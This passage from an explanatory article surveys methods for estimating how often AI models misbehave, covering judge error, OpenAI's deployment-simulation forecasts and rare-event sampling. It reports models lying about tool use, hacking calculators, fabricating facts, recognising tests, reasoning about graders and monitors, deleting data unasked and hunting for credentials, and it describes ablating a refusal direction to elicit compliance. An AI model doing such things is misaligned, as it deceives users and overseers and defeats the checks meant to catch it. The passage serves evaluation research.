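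Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest's safety models give each item a risk score, and the system is more likely to sample items with high scores and many views. When it calculates the rate, an item whose score made it ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. This method raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy, without biasing the estimate.

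Sampling should favour risky items only up to a point. In a simulation with 10,000 sampled items, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score produced an interval 2.9 times wider than that narrowed one, even though 20% of the sampled items were violations. A few low-scoring items still got into the sample, and each counted for so much that it could change the estimate substantially.

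Risk-weighted sampling reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. When the system weights low-risk items back up to their true share, it also weights up the false positives among them. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% will produce an estimate 90% too high.

For that reason, Pinterest writes the judge's instructions to minimize false positives while still catching enough violations. It plans its human checks around the number of harmless items it needs, because that number determines how precisely it can estimate the false positive rate. It also draws the items that people check from the same weighted sample, in case the judge does worse on items that many people see.

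Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the chatbot example, the false positive rate is 85% of the reported rate.

Pinterest is also suspicious of sudden increases, because judging errors tend to push a low rate upwards. When an alert goes off, the company relabels the same items and has experts review the ones that affected the result most. It keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how much of any reported rate is error.

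### When the judge reports nothing

A judge that flags nothing causes a different problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They compared the problems people found by reading the full conversations with those the agent's automatic quality check had caught. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). Across several batches, they estimated that it caught about 18%.

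The check passed all 100 conversations in a batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover them, because a reported rate of zero makes the numerator −*f*, so the corrected estimate is at most zero.

The rule of three limits only the reported rate. After 100 conversations with no reported failures, the upper limit on that rate is 3%. If the check were known to catch 20% of defective conversations, the upper limit on the true rate would be 15%. But a check that caught none of 23 known defects might catch almost nothing, and would then report zero whatever the true rate was. A reading of zero therefore gives no bound on the true rate unless separate evidence shows that the check can detect the problem.

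The AI judge had detected many of the defects. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. It could score only three qualities (understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalization), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores had no effect on whether a conversation passed, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

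The figure of one in five therefore describes the whole checking system and is weak evidence of how well language models can spot such defects. It also comes from one agent and from simulated conversations that favoured difficult orders. In other evaluations too, the evaluator has to measure the sensitivity of the entire process that produces the count, including any step that discards the judge's findings.

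Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were flagged by both. If the human labels are incomplete, the judge's true sensitivity may be lower than measured.

### Does the error cancel when one judge labels both sides?

An evaluator who only wants to compare two models might argue that the judge's errors don't matter, since the same judge labels both. This is partly right. If the judge has the same sensitivity and false positive rate on both models, the false positives cancel when she subtracts one reported rate from the other:

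*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*s* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

The measured difference will have the right sign, so she can still detect that one model is worse, but it will equal the true difference multiplied by *J*. With the chatbot judge, a fall of 10 per 100,000 appears as 9. With a judge whose *J* is 0.3, it would appear as 3. False positives also add noise even when they cancel on average, which is why she needed 2.2 million replies from each version.

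If the judge's error rates differ between versions, the measured change can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the new version of the chatbot gives more detailed medical answers, and the judge's false positive rate on harmless replies rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. The true rate of dangerous advice has halved, but the reported rate rises from 118 to 119 per 100,000 replies. Hiding from the judge which version wrote each reply wouldn't help, because the replies themselves cause the extra false positives.

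Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models. He had two judges decide whether the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, led to the right answer on exam questions, and compared the verdicts with the answer key. In biology, Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen. But Gemma was 12.7 points behind according to one judge's labels (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3) and 11.5 points behind according to the other's.

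The first judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates measured on Qwen alone made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times the true gap.

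A comparison can also come out right by luck. On law questions, the first judge's labels gave a difference of 2.5 points between Gemma and Qwen, close to the true 2.6, because the judge overrated both models by almost the same amount. It accepted 72.3% of Gemma's answers when only 33.4% were correct, and the comparison alone would not have revealed these errors.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference. That difference can warn of a distorted comparison, but it isn't enough to show that a comparison is safe. In mathematics, the measured difference was small enough to be chance, yet both judges' labels put Gemma significantly behind when the two models were practically tied.

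For rare behaviour, checking that the judge's error rates are the same for both models takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of telling a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.11%, the evaluator would need about 1.6 million harmless replies from each model. It would be easier to have people read the flagged replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. They would confirm about 18 per 100,000 replies for the old chatbot and 9 for the new one, whatever the judge's false positive rates were. A difference in the judge's sensitivity could still mislead the evaluator, since the new chatbot would also have fewer confirmed cases if its dangerous advice were harder to recognize.

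## Do rates measured before release match the rates after it?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate a rate for replies the model hasn't given yet. A test set of difficult prompts can't supply that rate because it doesn't show how often users send such prompts. In OpenAI's deployment-simulation study, Williams and colleagues used ordinary conversations instead, then checked their forecasts against real traffic.

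### How the simulation works

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and have the new model answer each one without seeing the old reply or anything after it. They first run their automated audit on the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour to add to the list. They then finalize the judge's instructions for each kind and use the resulting rates as forecasts. After the release, they run the same judge on the new model's real replies.

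The same judge labels outputs from before and after release, so a forecast can match the later measurement perfectly even if both are far from the true rate. For deceptive behaviours, the judge also reads the model's written reasoning, so its accuracy depends on whether that reasoning reveals the deception.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or where the conversation would go next. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

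The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful content or replies that reinforce a user's delusions, and nine other behaviours, most of them deceptive, such as inventing the result of a search. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and conversations from users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates without seeing the real ones, but analysed the earlier models in retrospect.

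### How close the forecasts came

The study measures error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. According to OpenAI, the median error was 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

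| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It implied that the problem had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when the rate had more than tripled.

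A median error of 1.5 is about what an evaluator would have got, on the published rates, by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. That figure calls for the same caution, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

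The simulation is more useful when rates change a lot. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

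Part of that gap comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the challenging prompts there, so that test predicted no change all three times, and Williams and colleagues counted each prediction as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation got nine of the ten large changes right and the challenging prompts got seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the challenging prompts got nine, both little better than chance.

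Before a release, an evaluator knows which changes the simulation predicts will be large, but not which ones will turn out to be. By the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those. Both mistakes were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted sharp falls in graphic violence and in help with violent crime, but the first barely changed and the second rose by about a quarter.

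### What the preregistered tests found

Besides their claim about new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues had preregistered two claims about accuracy. They predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than either GPT-5.2's rates or estimates based on the challenging prompts.

They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast *p* and a real count of *K* cases in *N* replies, the penalty is

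−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

They took the difference between the two methods' penalties for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. To judge whether the average could be due to chance, they recalculated it with every possible combination of plus and minus signs, just over a million.

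The first claim failed. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average penalty was slightly higher, and about 66% of the sign combinations gave a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one (*p* = 0.66).

This score gives common behaviours far more weight than rare ones. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened its average about as much as its excellent forecast for lying about tools improved it. Its better forecast for extremism, a much rarer behaviour, had about a seventieth of that effect. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. The test therefore doesn't support the first claim, but it is also weak evidence that the old rates are the better guide.

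Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. Its error was smaller than that of the old rates for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. The first figure makes the simulation look better than it is, because it covers only kinds whose rates changed, where assuming no change is bound to be wrong.

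The second claim has a complicated history, because the researchers revised both the forecasts and the analysis.

| Version | *p* against GPT-5.2's rates | *p* against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the release but before seeing the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the real rates | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In April the researchers made the simulation more realistic and replaced their forecasts. After seeing the results, they found two errors. One had weakened the estimates from the challenging prompts, and the other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both had made the simulation look better than it was, so correcting them counts in the researchers' favour. But they say the final 0.047 shouldn't be treated as confirming the second claim. The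 forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release didn't significantly beat either alternative.

The challenging prompts were also a weak baseline in this test. Williams and colleagues converted failure rates on these prompts into forecasts of real rates by fitting a line for each kind of misbehaviour to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts on non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

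The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate on large changes as a main result. Neither that article nor OpenAI's announcement mentioned that the first claim had failed.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users' conversations change between the sample and the release. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by simulating GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from its own deployment. The conversations are the same, so any difference between the simulated and real replies must come from the simulation. The change in conversations explains the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations and its simulated rates on GPT-5.2's.

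The errors from the simulation and from using older conversations multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast will be only 25% too low, which hides the simulation's 50% error.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating replies through different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. The choice of conversations caused less error, and sampling only the most recent ones might reduce it further, given how much rates vary within a single deployment. But the four models were fairly similar products. A much more capable new model may attract requests that nobody sent to the old one, so a sample of old conversations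 would miss them.

Some errors were consistent from model to model, but using one model's error to correct the next model's forecast evidently doesn't work in general. The simulation gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the simulated rates gives 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer than 36.5. But applying the same correction to all nine kinds of disallowed content improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged.

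### Can the models tell that it is a test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the measured rate too low. Williams and colleagues checked for this in three ways with GPT-5.2. In the first, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations.

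The evaluations were easy to recognize from formats such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations had no such clues because real users had written them. In many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out what ChatGPT could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not have considered the possibility while answering, so the second measure was how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such mentions appeared in 0.018% of real replies, 0.007% of simulated replies and 26.8% of replies in a group of tests for scheming. Most of the mentions in that group came from one test, which invites the model to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test made up about 6,000 of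 the group's 10,000 replies and had a rate of 44%, while eight of the other 14 tests had no mentions.

The third measure was "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer. It occurred in 0.12% of real replies and 0.076% of simulated ones. In the traditional evaluations, the rate ranged from 0.84% on a set of research questions to 76% on tests that tempt the model to cheat.

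On all three measures, the simulation showed slightly less awareness than real use. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter attributed this to tool failures and unexpected file changes, which may make the model suspect a test and which happen more often in real use than in a simulation without realistic tools. If so, the rate was lower partly because the simulation was unrealistic.

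### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. To find out how well they could do without it, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

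Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is not much better than chance. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but should be wary of using it to rank two similar models. A sample of 100,000 is also too small to measure the rarest behaviours precisely.

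Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the judge didn't see this reasoning, the average error for deceptive behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to measure how well public data predicts their own models' behaviour.

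### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model make up the response to each command.

They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own staff used Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could look at the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier commands and their results. It could also read from network services but not change anything on them.

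To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. When they simulated GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

The record of the original run helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, so the simulation may be least realistic when the new model does something the old one wouldn't have done. That is the behavior an evaluator most wants to see. An average over 120,000 runs would hardly show this loss of realism, because most of the runs are ordinary.

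### Forecasts published since

OpenAI has included forecasts of this kind in several of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that this was partly because it had removed personal details from the conversations, which could lead the judge to flag fabrications where there were none.

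OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares a simulation of the main new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both cancel. It forecasts about 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI tested each kind of misbehaviour at the 10% level with no correction for multiple comparisons. If it tested about 20 kinds, as in the earlier study, chance could account for up to two of these four changes.

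The card also gives the error from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, an error that an evaluator can calculate before the new model comes out. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for deceptive behaviours. The simulation of Sol showed no calculator hacking, but the earlier simulation had missed about 95% of it in GPT-5.4, so the reliability of the Sol result depends on how well the simulation has been repaired since.

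The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the attention to real traffic because typical behaviour matters more than whether someone can trick a model into a few hateful statements. Results on difficult prompts can differ from results in real use, as they did for an update in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies in deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for the new version of Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new version with real users. The report does not include a simulated forecast.

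OpenAI never properly checked its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the model's real rates. It had changed its simulation so much between April and July that it considered the comparison unfair. It promised to prioritize such checks in future, which will require keeping the old judge and sampling rules until it has applied them to the new model's traffic.

The closest thing to a check was OpenAI's internal use of Sol. The simulation predicted that Sol, as a coding agent, would more often take actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data without asking, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff began to use the model. But some of the simulated conversations came from staff already using an early version of Sol, so this wasn't entirely a forecast.

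OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a forecast for internal coding work. On 54,218 past tasks, the judge flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for seriously unwanted actions. The gap of 39 is about 3.8 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, even though its total was lower.

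Some of the improvement may be due to the judge missing a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. The judge relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. A large drop in detection is less likely for the worst cases, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually obvious without the reasoning.

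Awareness of testing was also much higher than in the chat study. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, which used a mixture of models. When OpenAI dropped every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also found nearly identical rates of metagaming in simulated and real use. But these checks can only detect awareness that a model writes down. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that Astra writes down less than its predecessors, so the true rate may be higher.

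## How can behaviour too rare for the pool be estimated?

Direct counting cannot estimate how often a behaviour occurs if it is too rare to appear in the pool. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple case of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random inputs to very small language models and tried to estimate how often a model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) would be one particular token, when this happened too rarely to find by random sampling.

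Later work addresses the same question for harmful replies. An evaluator can measure the risk of ordinary prompts and extrapolate to worse ones, or deliberately make the behaviour more common and correct the estimate for the increase.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A thousand test prompts that all draw harmless replies may still differ greatly in risk. The elicitation probability, which is the chance that a prompt draws a harmful reply, may be one in 30,000 for one prompt and one in a billion for another. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every test prompt, measure how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend the trend to a much larger number of prompts.

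Sampling each prompt thousands of times would take a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used a shortcut. They chose one harmful sentence in advance and multiplied the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model, however improbable the sentence is. But it gives the probability of only that exact sentence, and a model can give the same harmful information in many other words.

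The next step is to convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, shows that the highest of many random values tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ then follows a straight line:

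ln(share above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of *n* prompts should lie near the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, so they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

*p*(*n*) = e^(−e^(−ψ(*n*)))

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. On her fitted line, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 32 in a million. That makes *a* about −8.0 and *b* about −25.6. For 100,000 prompts, ln *n* is 11.5, the score is −1.76 and the elicitation probability is 0.3%. She therefore forecasts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will draw the harmful sentence about once in 340 attempts, compared with about once in 32,000 for the worst of her 1,000.

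The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the fit. If the line had put the one-in-1,000 prompt at 10 in a million instead of 32, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about one in 3,000, nearly nine times lower.

### How far off were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

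The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. With 1,000 test prompts, it was closer to 20-fold. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3,000-fold. A simpler method, which assumes all the scores follow a bell curve, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the truth 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

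The researchers also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 replies to each prompt and counted those containing a key word from the harmful instructions. The average error was only about 1.5-fold, but this test was easier because the forecasts went no further than 10,000 prompts and the probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples.

A developer may care more about the chance of any harmful reply than about the worst prompt. That chance can be high even when no prompt is especially dangerous. If 500,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 99.3% (1 − e⁻⁵). Forecasts that used 1,000 test prompts to estimate this chance for up to 500,000 prompts in use were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

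All these forecasts assume that the fitted line continues beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption over at most about three powers of ten, and suggest that forecasting for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six powers of ten, and the tail could depart from the line over that range.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that makes the model write the harmful sentence half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, so the trick almost certainly won't affect the fitted line. A deployment with 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The evaluator would still forecast a 0.3% chance of the harmful sentence for the worst prompt, but the true chance would probably be 50%.

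### Importance sampling

An evaluator can estimate the risk of a single prompt with importance sampling. She samples replies from a second model that misbehaves more often, then weights each harmful reply to correct for the higher rate.

Let *p*(*x*) be the released model's probability of giving reply *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The rate she wants is the sum over all possible replies:

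*P* = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

If the second model gives reply *x* with probability *q*(*x*), she can multiply and divide each term by *q*(*x*) without changing the sum:

*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

This is now an average over the second model's replies, in which each harmful reply counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and each harmless one as zero. Pinterest's sampling system corrects for oversampling risky items in the same way. The equation holds as long as the second model can give every harmful reply that the released model can.

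Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot about a missed dose. The released model wrongly says to double the next dose in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and a less safe model says so in 20% of replies. Each dangerous reply from the less safe model has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. If 100 of its 500 replies are dangerous, the estimated rate for the released model is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 10 per 100,000.

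That estimate has a standard error of about 9%. In 500 replies from the released model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of finding no dangerous advice. She would need about 1.25 million replies from that model to get the same standard error.

Real savings are much smaller, because replies differ in wording and therefore in weight. A reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences build up. If the released model is 5% more likely than the second model to choose each of 200 tokens, the reply's weight is about 17,000. A few replies with huge weights can then largely determine the estimate. The evaluator therefore needs a second model that misbehaves often but otherwise writes much like the released model.

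### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the second model by changing the released one while it runs. They compare the model's average internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing that direction makes the model more likely to comply. They can also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings they expect to give the most stable estimate.

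They tested this on 313 plainly worded harmful requests and five open models with between 1 and about 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they sampled 10,000 replies to each request directly. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. On two of the models, it also measured flattery and invented facts at least as well as direct sampling did, with the biggest gains where the behaviour was rarest.

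The direct samples also show how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it uses only one reply per request. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request at random, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. But some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a request would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 attempts. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the released model's replies.

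The comparison also covers only the easier cases, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful reply to check the estimate against. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the direct sample would contain only one harmful reply on average, so even some of the included comparisons are rough. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling put the probability of a harmful reply at five in a trillion. Direct sampling can't show whether such a reply is that rare or whether the altered model just fails in a different way.

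### Extrapolating from a mixture of two models

Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, estimates rare behaviour using a fitted line and a less safe copy of the released model. The copy has had its refusal direction removed. The method mixes the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. A setting α controls the mixture, from 0 for the less safe copy to 1 for the released model.

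As α rises, the model complies with harmful requests less often. In tests with Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly with α once the rate was below 50%. An evaluator can therefore measure compliance at values of α where it is common and extend the line to α = 1. If the model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, the estimated rate at α = 1 is one in 100,000.

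The main test used harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate those it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never would. Logit path extrapolation matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. This saving applies to ranking requests by risk, and doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but the samples for that comparison came from the fully altered copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to make the estimates stable.

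### When the less safe model fails differently

Both methods can go badly wrong if the released model has a kind of failure that the less safe copy rarely shows. Suppose the medical chatbot still gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 100,000 replies, but it tells the patient to double the dose in only one of those 10 and to stop taking the medicine in the other nine. The less safe copy still says to double the dose in 20% of replies, but says to stop in only one reply in a million.

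Among 500 replies from the copy, the evaluator would find about 100 that say to double the dose and almost certainly none that say to stop. The weight for doubling is now 0.00001/0.2, or 0.00005, so she would estimate the rate of dangerous advice at one per 100,000. Her 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 per 100,000, but the true rate is 10 per 100,000.

Importance sampling is still correct on average in this example, but an evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate. About once in 2,000 repetitions, the sample would include a reply that says to stop. That reply would have a weight of 90 and would raise the estimate to about 18%, or 1,800 times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

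In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage. They train a less safe copy of the model to produce the event more often, while limiting how far it moves from the original. They adjust the limit according to how unequal the weights become, since a few very large weights are a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. But that sign wouldn't appear in the chatbot example, because all 100 dangerous replies would have the same weight.

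Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they could estimate separately. For particular tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. Once trained on GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 120 million parameters, the method needed only 128 samples per estimate to bring 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average, for events rarer than one in ten million. The largest model they tried had about 2.6 billion parameters. A particular token is also much easier to define than dangerous advice, which can take many forms.

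Other methods have trouble finding isolated kinds of failure too. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) changes a reply a little at a time and accepts or rejects each change. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it never reached events with probabilities below about one in 100,000, which they attribute to the small steps. Of the methods Wu and Hilton compared, importance sampling worked best. Their version searches for inputs that trigger the rare token, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest tokens the search often finds none, and the estimate falls to zero.

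An evaluator can avoid the huge weights by drawing half her samples from the released model and treating the two halves as one mixture, which caps every reply's weight at 2. But the 250 replies from the released model would have only about a 2% chance of including one that says to stop, so her estimate would usually still be ten times too low. She would have a better chance of finding the missing kind of reply if she tried several less safe models made in different ways.

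*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the released model rather than a less safe one. The evaluator has the model write many replies at once and pauses it at intervals to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in harm. She makes extra copies of those that seem more likely to, and divides each reply's weight among its copies. If a reply with a weight of 1/100 becomes five copies, each gets 1/500. The estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, and the evaluator can reuse the same replies if she later changes her definition of harm. However, a failure that begins like an ordinary reply would get few extra copies, so a small sample could miss it.

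### Models seen only from outside

Importance sampling requires token probabilities from both models, and steering requires access to a model's internals. Outside researchers usually have neither for the leading commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that requires only the model's replies. It searches for prompts that cause extreme behaviour while tracking how rare those prompts are.

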